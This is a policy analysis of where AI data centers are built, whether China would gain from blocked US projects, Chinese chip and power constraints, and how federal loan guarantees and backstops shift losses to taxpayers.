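| Possession of the trained model | Anyone with a copy of its weights | No, because a copy can leave over a network |

Governments can claim jurisdiction over a data center in two main ways. Under the territorial principle, a country's law applies to what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it also applies to the country's own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

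*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these claims overlap. It searched news reports, government announcements and industry databases up to the third quarter of 2024, and found 775 existing or planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the value, and another 36 percent had no identified operator, so American companies operated about three quarters of the value with an identified operator. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent by value.

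These estimates are rough because investment is an imperfect measure of computing power, some planned projects will never open, and China discloses little about its sites. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim gives control only if the government can enforce it and the company cooperates. Even so, the US government has a legal claim on a great deal of computing power outside the United States.

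Losing access to new chips affects a site more slowly. Even a site in Texas depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, but if deliveries stop, the chips already installed keep working. The operator just cannot replace them as they age.

### Where the building stands and where the power lies

OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates divides these kinds of control between the Emirati and US governments. The Emirati government has jurisdiction over the site and can direct the utilities that power it. The US government can give orders to an American operator and refuse to license more chips. If the Emirates seized the site, they would have working chips but no replacements and no updates to the American models. Seizure would serve a government poorly if it wanted its country to be an AI hub for decades. It would be more attractive to a ruler who expected AI to decide a conflict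 within months, so the danger of seizure depends on how much of the stakes premise is true.

A more immediate danger in the Gulf has been attack by a neighboring country. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and its military has publicly threatened the Stargate site. American ownership and chips do not protect a data center from drones. The risk of attack is a strong argument for building at home, but it equally supports building in Canada or Finland.

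If a foreign company owns a data center in Texas, American courts and inspectors can reach the building, the staff and the chips. The US government can also review foreign investments before they go ahead. The owner takes the profits and may choose the customers, but must follow American law. In this case, location gives the United States most of the control that the premise claims. It does not guarantee a supply of new chips, however, and the trained models belong to whichever company rents the machines.

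Location matters much less when a Chinese company rents chips in a third country. A new data center in Ohio would not affect that company, which can train a model abroad and download the weights. The operator can end the service, but it cannot take back weights that have already been downloaded. Any control has to come earlier, from rules on who may rent chips and what they may do with them. Richardson and colleagues describe how operators could keep records, check customers' use of compute and enforce such rules. An American operator would have to obey a US law requiring this.

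Thieves could also steal a model from an American site without entering the country. They would still need chips to run it, but China has enough to use a stolen model extensively. A hostile host government would make theft easier, as Aschenbrenner warned. But security also depends on the people, software and procedures at each site, so a carelessly run site in Texas could be a greater risk than a well-guarded one in Norway. Every additional site that holds a copy of the weights is also another place to protect.

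Europe's position is the reverse of the American one. If American companies owned every large data center in a European country, its government could still tax and inspect the centers, insist that certain data stay in the country and require the owners to work with local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider these real advantages, because a company that has invested in a country is easier to bargain with than one that serves it from abroad. But they accept that the host country does not automatically control the models, and that a local copy of a model soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

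Tech Policy Press reports that the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with requirements for European ownership as well as location, and aims to effectively keep non-EU providers from running infrastructure for sensitive work. American companies have responded by offering foreign governments "sovereign" products, but Stanford HAI finds that these often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies where it depends on others, buys from several suppliers and makes it easier to switch between them.

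Although these American-owned data centers are in Europe, European governments worry that Washington could use American companies to cut them off. This suggests that having data centers on home soil does not by itself give a country control. For the United States, building at home mainly secures jurisdiction and protection from attack. Both matter a great deal for military systems and for training the most capable models, but less for sites used to answer ordinary customers' questions, which could make up much of the future building if inference outgrows training.

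### Whether racing makes everyone less safe

Acting on both premises could be a mistake even if they are true. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that a race, and even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A developer that stops to test a model loses time to one that does not, so neither has much reason to stop if both believe that the winner takes everything.

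Rendall and colleagues distinguish three dangers. The United States could start a race and lose it. A race could also lead to war, because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Two governments could each believe they would win, or one could attack for fear of falling behind. Finally, people could lose control of AI systems much more capable than themselves, and having the data centers on home soil would not protect against that.

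Like Mitch Jones, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since questioned whether the two countries are in the same race, in a 2025 article titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. An article in Transformer supports this view, citing the AI+ Initiative and the five-year plan of March 2026, which mentions exploring paths to general AI but commits to none. It also finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralize compute. The Transformer article is not independent support, because it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's reported $295 billion computing program also makes the claim about centralization harder to maintain, although a government could want such a program simply to spread AI through its economy.

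Beijing's aims can change, and American policy may influence them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's language about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted this effect, though a single remark is weak evidence of it.

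### A lead for democracies or faster building for everyone

Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a close race is dangerous, because the pressure to neglect safety grows as a rival gets nearer. They conclude that democracies should seek a clear lead, which would give them time for proper oversight. They also expect authoritarian countries to have more accidents, because officials there hide bad news, as Soviet officials did before the Chernobyl disaster. They say the world needs "a shift in relative progress" towards democracies rather than faster building overall.

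They propose to bring this about through a loose coalition of democracies, without a formal organization. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, Australia solar power and Europe capital. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but the United States, its major allies and India together generate more than China. The members would speed up one another's investments, conduct joint safety research and agree on common rules for testing and for reporting accidents. They could also give one another preferential access to chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would include the Gulf states as partners but warn against relying on them, partly because the whole region generated only about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 9,500 in China.

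The coalition is a better answer to the stakes premise than building everything at home, and it implies that computing power on allied soil is often good enough. But it has weaknesses as a safety policy. A lead reduces danger only if the leader uses the time to be careful, and three or four months does not allow much care. American companies also compete with one another, and if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that this is the real race, a wider lead over China would still leave each of them under pressure to release the next model first. Faster permits and grid connections across the democratic world would also increase the total amount of building as well as the democracies' share of it.

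Some policies change countries' relative positions without speeding up AI as a whole. Export controls hold back one side, and better protection against theft and distillation preserves a lead a country already has. Anthropic favors export controls but also wants faster building, while Nvidia's chip sales to China would narrow the gap and add to total computing power.

Most of the domestic lobbying ignores the distinction. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it for every proposal, according to Transformer. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, saying it would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "deregulation sacrifice" in domestic policy. Yet one of the main benefits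 of a lead is supposed to be time for safety testing. The lobbyists also disagree with Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to win but advise governments not to spend scarce public funds on such a profitable industry.

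## Whether China would build what the United States does not

The displacement premise, that China will build what the United States does not, can be true only if refusing a project in Ohio leads, directly or indirectly, to China getting more chips.

### What happens to a blocked project

A developer who loses a site can build elsewhere in the United States, build in another country or give up. Good evidence on how often each happens is scarce.

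Developers commonly avoid obstacles by moving planned data centers to friendly states, often far from big cities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit this for the speed of American building. Moving delays projects somewhat but barely changes how much gets built nationally. It may get harder, because legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, which have all welcomed data centers, have proposed bills to block new ones.

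Developers also move projects across borders. Some have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because the German grid is congested. If an American project moved to Belgium or Canada, the United States would lose computing power, but China would not gain any unless a Chinese company rented that computing power.

If the developer gives up, another buyer with electricity to spare will usually take the chips meant for the site, because demand for them exceeds supply. China's gain depends on who buys them. Chips would go unused only if power were short everywhere, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that some could end up in warehouses if operators commit to deliveries before their power is ready.

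Some blocked projects would probably not have been built anyway. Developers often file speculative requests for power, or several requests for one project. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center power requests "vanish" once developers have to pay. A list of blocked projects can greatly overstate the computing power lost.

### What a year's delay costs

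Delays could push developers to build abroad even where nobody turns them down. To estimate how strong that pressure is, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a hypothetical 100 MW data center filled with Nvidia GB200 chips. They calculated its value over a twelve-year life in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia.

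For each country, they estimated the costs of construction, equipment, power and staff, the taxes, and the time from approval to running chips. They assumed the owner could at first charge $10 an hour for a GB200, would sell 70 percent of the available hours and would replace the chips every four years. They discounted future income by about 6 percent a year after inflation and added an estimate of the site's value at the end of the twelve years. They put the value of the American data center at roughly $10 billion.

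They also worked out how much of that value various setbacks would destroy:

| Change to the American data center | Value lost |
|---|---|
| It opens a year late | About $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The state removes its usual tax incentives | $338 million |
| It opens three months late | About $178 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
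| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| The owner can no longer deduct the full cost of equipment upfront | $61 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from receiving the same money later. At a 6 percent discount rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $9.4 billion today, a loss close to the model's $550 million. The $550 million is the owner's loss and excludes any loss to the country from having less computing power that year.

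The Emirates ranked first and the United States second, largely because their projects are the quickest, at about 22 and 24 months. Germany came last, at 42 months. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If they took nine months less, it would rank first. The Emirati estimate leaves out the war with Iran. In a scenario where the war delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates fell to sixth.

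The cost of delay is a firmer result than the exact ranking. The countries near the top are close together, with the Emirates only 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland, Canada and India must be within 5.5 percent of the United States, since a delay that lowers the American value by that much puts them ahead. The model uses the same assumed revenue for every country, but a 5 percent change in revenue would alter a site's value by about 8.5 percent. The timelines are also best guesses based on a few projects in each country.

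China is not among the ten countries, so the model cannot show that American delay sends projects there. An American company also could not legally install GB200s in China. The model calculates the value of one site at a time, but Finland might be an excellent place for one 100 MW data center and still lack the transmission lines for fifty. An American site that opens a year late is still worth more than $9 billion, so many developers would wait.

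In the model, long delays give companies a financial reason to consider building abroad. But three of the four countries that would overtake the United States are democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues want as partners. Only the fourth, the United Arab Emirates, raises a concern about China, because of its close ties to Beijing.

### Where China gets its computing power

If the United States refused to build, China could gain only through one of the channels that already supply it with computing power. ChinaTalk estimated in early 2026 that Chinese companies could use computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power China's AI developers and users need, was almost the same.

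| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Could a blocked American project add to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | Yes, if the chips go to an operator with Chinese customers |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | No |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | Only if Washington allows more sales |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | Possibly, if more chips pass through careless or dishonest buyers |

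The rental figure is the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Much of it depends on a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That reason is weak, since training needs fast links between the chips but doesn't need a fast link to the developer's office.

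The displacement premise is strongest when Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Suppose a county in Ohio blocks a data center, and Nvidia sells the chips meant for it to an operator in Malaysia, who rents them to ByteDance. If the operator could not have bought them otherwise, the county's refusal has increased the computing power available to a Chinese company. The same thing could happen if an American company moved the project to Malaysia and took on Chinese customers there.

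In November 2026 the US government made this much harder. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, a new rule should keep companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19 a data center anywhere has needed a license for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license as well, although American-owned ones are exempt if the seller reports the sale. The rule is too new to know how well it works, but it addresses the problem directly, regardless of permit decisions in Ohio.

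Smuggling also runs through third countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation, rents chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

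Lehane expected that if the United States was slow, money would go to Chinese projects instead. Extra money could help Chinese companies rent or smuggle more chips, but it would do little to increase chip production in China, because Chinese factories are short of components and advanced machines.

### The electron gap

Advocates of building at home often cite China's power plants as proof that it is ready to overtake the United States. In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, a letter from OpenAI to the White House science office, Park (2025) quantified the "electron gap" by reporting that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW.

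Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment. The energy it delivers over a year depends on how close to capacity it runs on average. A gigawatt of nuclear capacity running at 90 percent delivers about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, while a gigawatt of solar averaging 20 percent delivers about 1.8. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, so it supplies far less energy than 429 GW of nuclear plants would. But most of the new American capacity was solar too, so comparing energy instead of capacity does not narrow the gap between the countries much.

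China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, but little of it goes to AI. All of China's data centers, including those that do no AI work, use 1.68 percent of its electricity, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank. They use less electricity than American data centers do. Parts of western China sometimes waste more than 30 percent of their potential wind and solar output.

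AI chips need little power compared with the capacity China is adding. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needed by all AI chips counted worldwide at just over 10 GW in January 2026. The Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would need less than 2 GW, under half a percent of the power capacity China added in 2024.

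Electricity therefore does not limit China, and the electron gap is mainly a problem for American developers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce. If the United States stopped building tomorrow, China would have no more chips to power than before.

### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million, which on average do almost seven times as many calculations per second as Huawei's. Measured by the computing power of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output would be 6 percent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei accounts for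 more than three quarters of domestic computing power.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layers of memory stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use HBM made in China. Half of the total will use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on a stockpile of South Korean HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

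Making the processors is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warned that local chip production could delay China's building plans. A separate Tom's Hardware article cited a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei chip takes about eight months to manufacture in China, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result with more generous assumptions. It found that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its output would fall from 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is improving faster. Both organisations count calculations per second, which makes Huawei look worse than a comparison of memory speed would. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei to reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 using Chinese HBM.

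Chinese news reports from autumn 2026 are more optimistic. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma Tong, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei brought forward its next Ascend chip by three quarters, to early 2027. The same newspaper reported that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was seven times that of a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT attributed the increase to both greater production and higher prices during a worldwide memory shortage. Because of those higher prices, and because most of CXMT's memory is not HBM, the revenue figure gives little indication of how many more AI chips China can make.

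Chinese developers have shown that they can train large models on the chips they have. The South Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing the Global Times, reported that China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Huawei chips. The delivery company Meituan used 50,000 Chinese chips to train another. By ChinaTalk's conversion, China Telecom's cluster had the computing power of about 6,300 Nvidia H100 chips, or a fortieth of that at OpenAI's site in Abilene. The founder of MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said a shortage of computing power was the biggest constraint on its latest model, which he rated 50 out of 100.

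Nvidia is not currently filling the gap through legal sales. Its fourth-quarter forecast assumes no revenue from data center chips in China, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026).

### Why China is building, and what stands idle

China plans a $295 billion national program of linked computing centers, most of which state telephone companies would run, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026). At least 80 percent of the technology is supposed to be Chinese, so the program depends on scarce Chinese-made chips.

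The timing of China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is evidence that it was not a replacement for projects blocked in the United States. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that Chinese officials had announced an investment of about the same size in January 2025. They could not have been responding to the American bans and cancellations of 2026.

China also has reasons of its own to build. Its energy plan for 2026–2030 treats computing as a new source of electricity demand and calls for connecting it directly to clean power. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, infers that Beijing wants data centers in the west to use up surplus wind and solar power, and thinks this could lead to much higher spending. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American companies currently outspend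 the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Chinese companies may need to spend less partly because they use data centers that the state has paid for.

China's earlier building boom left a lot of capacity idle. Under a program that began in 2022, local governments in western China competed to attract data centers with subsidies and cheap power, even though most customers were in the east. The Strategist reports that some western sites use only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, compared with an official target of 60 percent. Beijing has since halted some expansions and discouraged new sites in cities where existing ones are underused.

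China can have idle buildings and a shortage of AI chips at the same time. The figure of 20 to 30 percent goes back at least to July 2025, when TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* described a plan to sell the unused capacity. Much of that capacity consisted of aging general-purpose processors, which are of little use for training large AI models. The empty sites show that buildings and cheap electricity do not produce useful computing power by themselves.

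### If China gets more chips

China's position would change if it could get many more advanced chips. Epoch AI considered an optimistic case in which Chinese memory factories expand about eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2030, which is at least thirteen times its 2026 output. The US government could ease the shortage much sooner by approving large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

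At Horinger's rate, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would need about 25 to 38 GW, although newer chips should use less. That would be at least half of the generating capacity the United States added in 2024, but less than a tenth of what China added. Chinese officials can also approve projects quickly and override local opposition, so most of the chips could be powered without delay.

Cheap electricity would help China less than plentiful electricity would. Power costs an American AI data center less than 10 percent of its revenue. The cost matters more for Chinese chips, which use more energy for the same work. Since November 2025, China has offered data centers that use domestic chips subsidies of up to half their power bills. The Strategist treats these subsidies partly as a sign of weak demand.

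If China had plenty of chips, it could build data centers whether or not the United States did. An American refusal to build would most likely increase Chinese construction by shifting customers. If American companies ran short of capacity, users in other countries might turn to Chinese providers, and the revenue would pay for more data centers. Chinese providers have too few chips to take on many of those customers now, but they could if they had more.

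### What American delay can still cost

Delay can shrink America's lead even if no project moves to China. Suppose the United States has 70 units of computing power and China has 10, and both expect to double within a year. The ratio would stay at seven to one. If delays cut American growth in half, the United States would have 105 units and China 20, a ratio of just over five to one. China would have built only what it had already planned. If the missing 35 units went to Canada and Finland, the democracies' combined lead would not shrink.

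The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, made this more modest kind of claim in the title of *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026). A country can lose an edge by slowing down while a rival keeps going.

Delays at American sites can keep a large amount of computing capacity out of use. If three quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to those sites, they will receive about 17 million H100-equivalents. Delaying a tenth of them for a year would keep 1.7 million out of use, almost twice what Huawei will make in 2026. But the United States would still add more than seventeen times as much capacity as Huawei that year. Delays would have to affect much of the country for years to erase that lead. Delays would become more dangerous towards 2030 if Chinese memory production grew as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic case, because China would then have both the chips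 and the electricity to run them.

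## What a government backstop is and what it costs

A government backstop is a promise to bear losses if a private borrower or project fails. It does not supply developers with power, permits or chips. The idea became widely known in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal guarantee for AI infrastructure. A backstop is one of several ways a government can support a private project, and they differ in who bears any losses and who receives any gains.

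### Seven forms of public help

| Form of help | What the government does | Who bears the loss | Who keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay the lender if the borrower does not | The owners first, then taxpayers | The owners. The government gets a fee at most |
| Direct loan | Lends the money itself | The owners first, then taxpayers | The owners. The government gets interest |
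| Tax credit | Cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends | The owners, but taxpayers give up the revenue either way | The owners |
| Purchase commitment | Promises to buy a set amount at a set price | Taxpayers if the price falls, the seller if it cannot deliver | The seller, or taxpayers if the market price rises above the agreed one |
| Equity stake | Buys shares in the company | Taxpayers and the other shareholders | Taxpayers and the other shareholders |
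| Regulatory favor | Relaxes a rule or speeds up a decision | Investors bear business losses, and the people the rule protected bear any harm | The owners, and perhaps their customers |
| Bailout | Gives any of this help to a company in financial trouble | Taxpayers take over losses from owners and lenders | Owners and lenders, unless the government bargains for a share |

A loan guarantee leaves taxpayers with almost the same risk as a direct loan. It looks cheaper because a bank or fund provides the money and the government pays only if the borrower defaults, whereas a direct loan requires the government to provide all the money at the start. A government can also guarantee only part of a loan, so that the lender shares any loss and has a reason to check the borrower carefully.

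A tax credit costs the government the same whether the project succeeds or fails. The project's owners still have most of their own money at risk, but the credit also goes to companies that would have built anyway. A purchase commitment protects a builder against weak demand, but not a chip factory that cannot make working chips, because it would have nothing to deliver.

Only an equity stake automatically gives taxpayers a share of the profits. Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that such stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. They would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently or favor it over its competitors.

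### When a rule change counts as a bailout

In *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992), the legal scholar Cheryl Block defined a bailout as government help intended to keep a financially distressed business from failing. She counted a company as distressed if it probably could not meet its obligations in the near future. An incentive subsidy instead rewards an activity the government wants more of, and healthy companies can usually get it too.

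Block divided bailouts into overt and covert ones. In an overt bailout, the government pays a company, lends it money or guarantees its loan, as it did for the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and the carmaker Chrysler in 1979. Covert bailouts work through taxes, regulation or trade. In 1981 Congress let loss-making companies in effect sell tax deductions they could not use, and Chrysler gained $68.3 million this way in three years. Congress also gave struggling steelmakers more time to meet clean-air limits. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs on large imported motorcycles at the request of Harley-Davidson, the only American company making engines of that size.

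Covert bailouts are harder for voters to notice and for officials to add up. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout* (2010), Block called for the federal budget to account for them.

In November 2026, critics called a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an AI bailout. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) described the bill as part of a White House plan to protect AI from "economic reality". In *Comments from the Editors*, Raskin and Karlsson (2026) wrote that the AI bailout begins with this bill, which they said would remove laws requiring public input into data center projects.

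Under Block's definition, a rule change that helps a healthy industry is a subsidy, not a bailout. The largest companies the bill would help can pay their debts, though its critics may be right that it gives too much away.

One of Block's examples makes the boundary less clear. In 1957 no nuclear power company was failing, but companies told Congress they would not enter the business if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act required them to buy all $60 million of the private insurance then available and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. Victims could recover nothing beyond that $560 million. Block called this a "prospective" bailout because the government agreed in advance to cover potentially ruinous losses. She acknowledged that the law was also meant to encourage nuclear power, which makes it look like an incentive subsidy.

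The example suggests that a rule change can be a bailout, even when no company is failing, if it moves a specific and potentially ruinous loss from companies to someone else. A legal limit on what AI developers owe the victims of a disaster would qualify. Some people in the industry already expect the government to take on that risk. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said the only way to deal with AI developers' liability was to ask the government to "nationalise us, please".

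A faster permit does not usually transfer that kind of loss. But it could rescue a company with heavy debts that might survive only if its site opened on time. If legislators passed a permitting bill partly to save such a company, the bill would be what Block called a "mixed-motive" bailout. The critics would need to show which companies were in trouble and that Congress meant to save them.

Whether a backstop is called a subsidy or a bailout affects what the government has to justify. Officials should explain why the construction would not happen without a subsidy, or why a company that needs a bailout cannot go through bankruptcy like any other.

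### A $10 billion example

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for five years to build a data center, paying only interest until it repays the whole sum at the end. Without a federal guarantee, it pays 9 percent interest, or $900 million a year. With one, it pays 5 percent, or $500 million a year, because the lender no longer has to worry about default. The company saves $400 million a year, or $2 billion over the five years.

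Now suppose that there is a 4 percent chance of default each year. The chance of getting through all five years is 0.96 multiplied by itself five times, or about 82 percent, which leaves an 18 percent chance of default. If the government can recover 40 percent of the loan by selling the chips and the building, a default costs it $6 billion. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such loans, is then:

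(1 − 0.96⁵) × 60 percent × $10 billion ≈ $1.1 billion

AI chips age fast, so the government might recover only 20 percent. A default would then cost $8 billion, and the expected loss would rise to about $1.5 billion.

The calculation treats a dollar in year five as worth the same as a dollar today. It counts five full years of interest savings, although an early default would end them sooner. It also assumes that the government guarantees the whole loan, charges no fee and owes the lender nothing for missed interest.

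The average doesn't show how different the two possible outcomes are. About four times out of five, the company saves $2 billion and the taxpayers pay nothing, so the guarantee appears to have been free. In the remaining cases, the taxpayers lose $6 billion or more. One successful loan is therefore poor evidence that guarantees are cheap.

The company saves $2 billion, while taxpayers expect to lose $1.1 billion. Most of the $0.9 billion difference is what a lender would have charged for bearing risk, and the rest would have covered its administrative costs and profit. Investors charge more than their average losses because loans tend to default in bad times, when their other investments are losing money too. The guarantee moves this risk to taxpayers, who are not paid for bearing it.

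The government could charge the company a fee of about 2.2 percent a year to cover the expected loss of $1.1 billion. A fee of 4 percent would also compensate taxpayers for the risk, but it would leave the company no better off than with an ordinary loan. A guarantee at the full market price contains no subsidy, so a company that would refuse to pay that price is seeking a subsidy as well as access to credit.

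### How the federal budget counts the risk

Federal accounting includes the expected loss on a loan or guarantee but leaves out compensation for bearing risk. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, agencies estimate the lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee when they commit to it. They forecast defaults, recoveries and fees, then convert those future sums to today's value using the interest rates on Treasury securities, which investors regard as risk-free.

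The alternative is to estimate "fair value", the price a private investor would put on the same promise. This adds a charge for market risk, the risk that losses will come when the economy is weak. In the $10 billion example, a guarantee with a $1.1 billion fee would show a cost of roughly zero in the official budget, but up to $0.9 billion to taxpayers at fair value.

The official and fair-value methods give very different totals. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of planned loans and guarantees, mostly for mortgages. By the official method, they would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime, while at fair value they would cost it $51.9 billion. The $226 billion of lending to businesses would cost $0.2 billion (0.1 percent of the amount lent) by the official method and $19 billion (8.4 percent)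 at fair value.

The business total includes $70 billion that the administration proposed for one Energy Department loan program, up from $24.2 billion the year before. Low official costs make it easier for Congress to approve increases like this.

Fair value is the better guide to whether a guarantee is worth giving, although the official method better forecasts average cash payments. Supporters of the official method can correctly say that the government pays no risk charge when it borrows and that a fair-value "cost" is not cash that anyone will spend. But taxpayers would have to cover the guarantees in a slump, when tax revenue is falling and more people need public help. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*, supporters of fair value want the budget to reflect this market risk. The Congressional Budget Office also considers fair value the more comprehensive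 measure.

### Why many AI loans could fail at once

A lender with many unrelated loans can predict its losses fairly well. According to Block, one of the usual conditions for private companies to insure a risk is that a single event is unlikely to hit many of the insured at once. Loans for AI data centers may not meet this condition.

Suppose the government guarantees twenty loans of $500 million each instead of one of $10 billion, with the same 18 percent chance of default on each. If the defaults are independent, the chance that ten or more loans fail is only about one in 700. If all twenty depend on the same event, there is an 18 percent chance that every loan fails and taxpayers lose $6 billion. The expected loss is $1.1 billion in both cases, but spreading the money over twenty projects makes a large loss less likely only if the defaults are independent.

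Real AI loans lie between these extremes and are probably closely linked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that customer demand affects a data center's returns more than anything else, and weak demand would hurt every site. Many sites also depend on rent from the same few AI developers. Some chip suppliers have invested in their own customers, so a slump could weaken a borrower and its backer together.

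The collateral makes this worse because its value can fall just as defaults rise. A lender who takes back a failed data center has to sell or rent out its chips. If the borrower failed because demand fell generally, other lenders will be selling similar chips at the same time, which pushes prices down. A much better chip could also make older ones less valuable everywhere. The 60 percent loss in the example could then become 80 percent.

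Some of these losses could reach the public even without a federal guarantee. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that private credit companies own many AI-related assets, and many of their parent companies also own life insurers. If bad loans made one of these insurers insolvent, state guaranty funds would pay its policyholders without a vote in Congress.

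### How a guarantee encourages borrowing

A guarantee can also let a company fund more of a project with debt. Lenders normally want the owners to put in a good deal of their own money, which absorbs the first losses. When the government covers the lender's losses, the lender has much less reason to insist on this. A lower interest rate also lets a company borrow more against the same income. A company that can spend $900 million a year on interest can borrow $10 billion at 9 percent or $18 billion at 5 percent.

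Suppose a data center costs $20 billion and earns $2 billion a year before interest:

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $10 billion at 9 percent | $18 billion at 5 percent |
| Owners' money | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Interest each year | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Owners' yearly return | 11 percent | 55 percent |
| Owners' loss if the site sells for $14 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
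| Taxpayers' loss in that sale | None | $4 billion |

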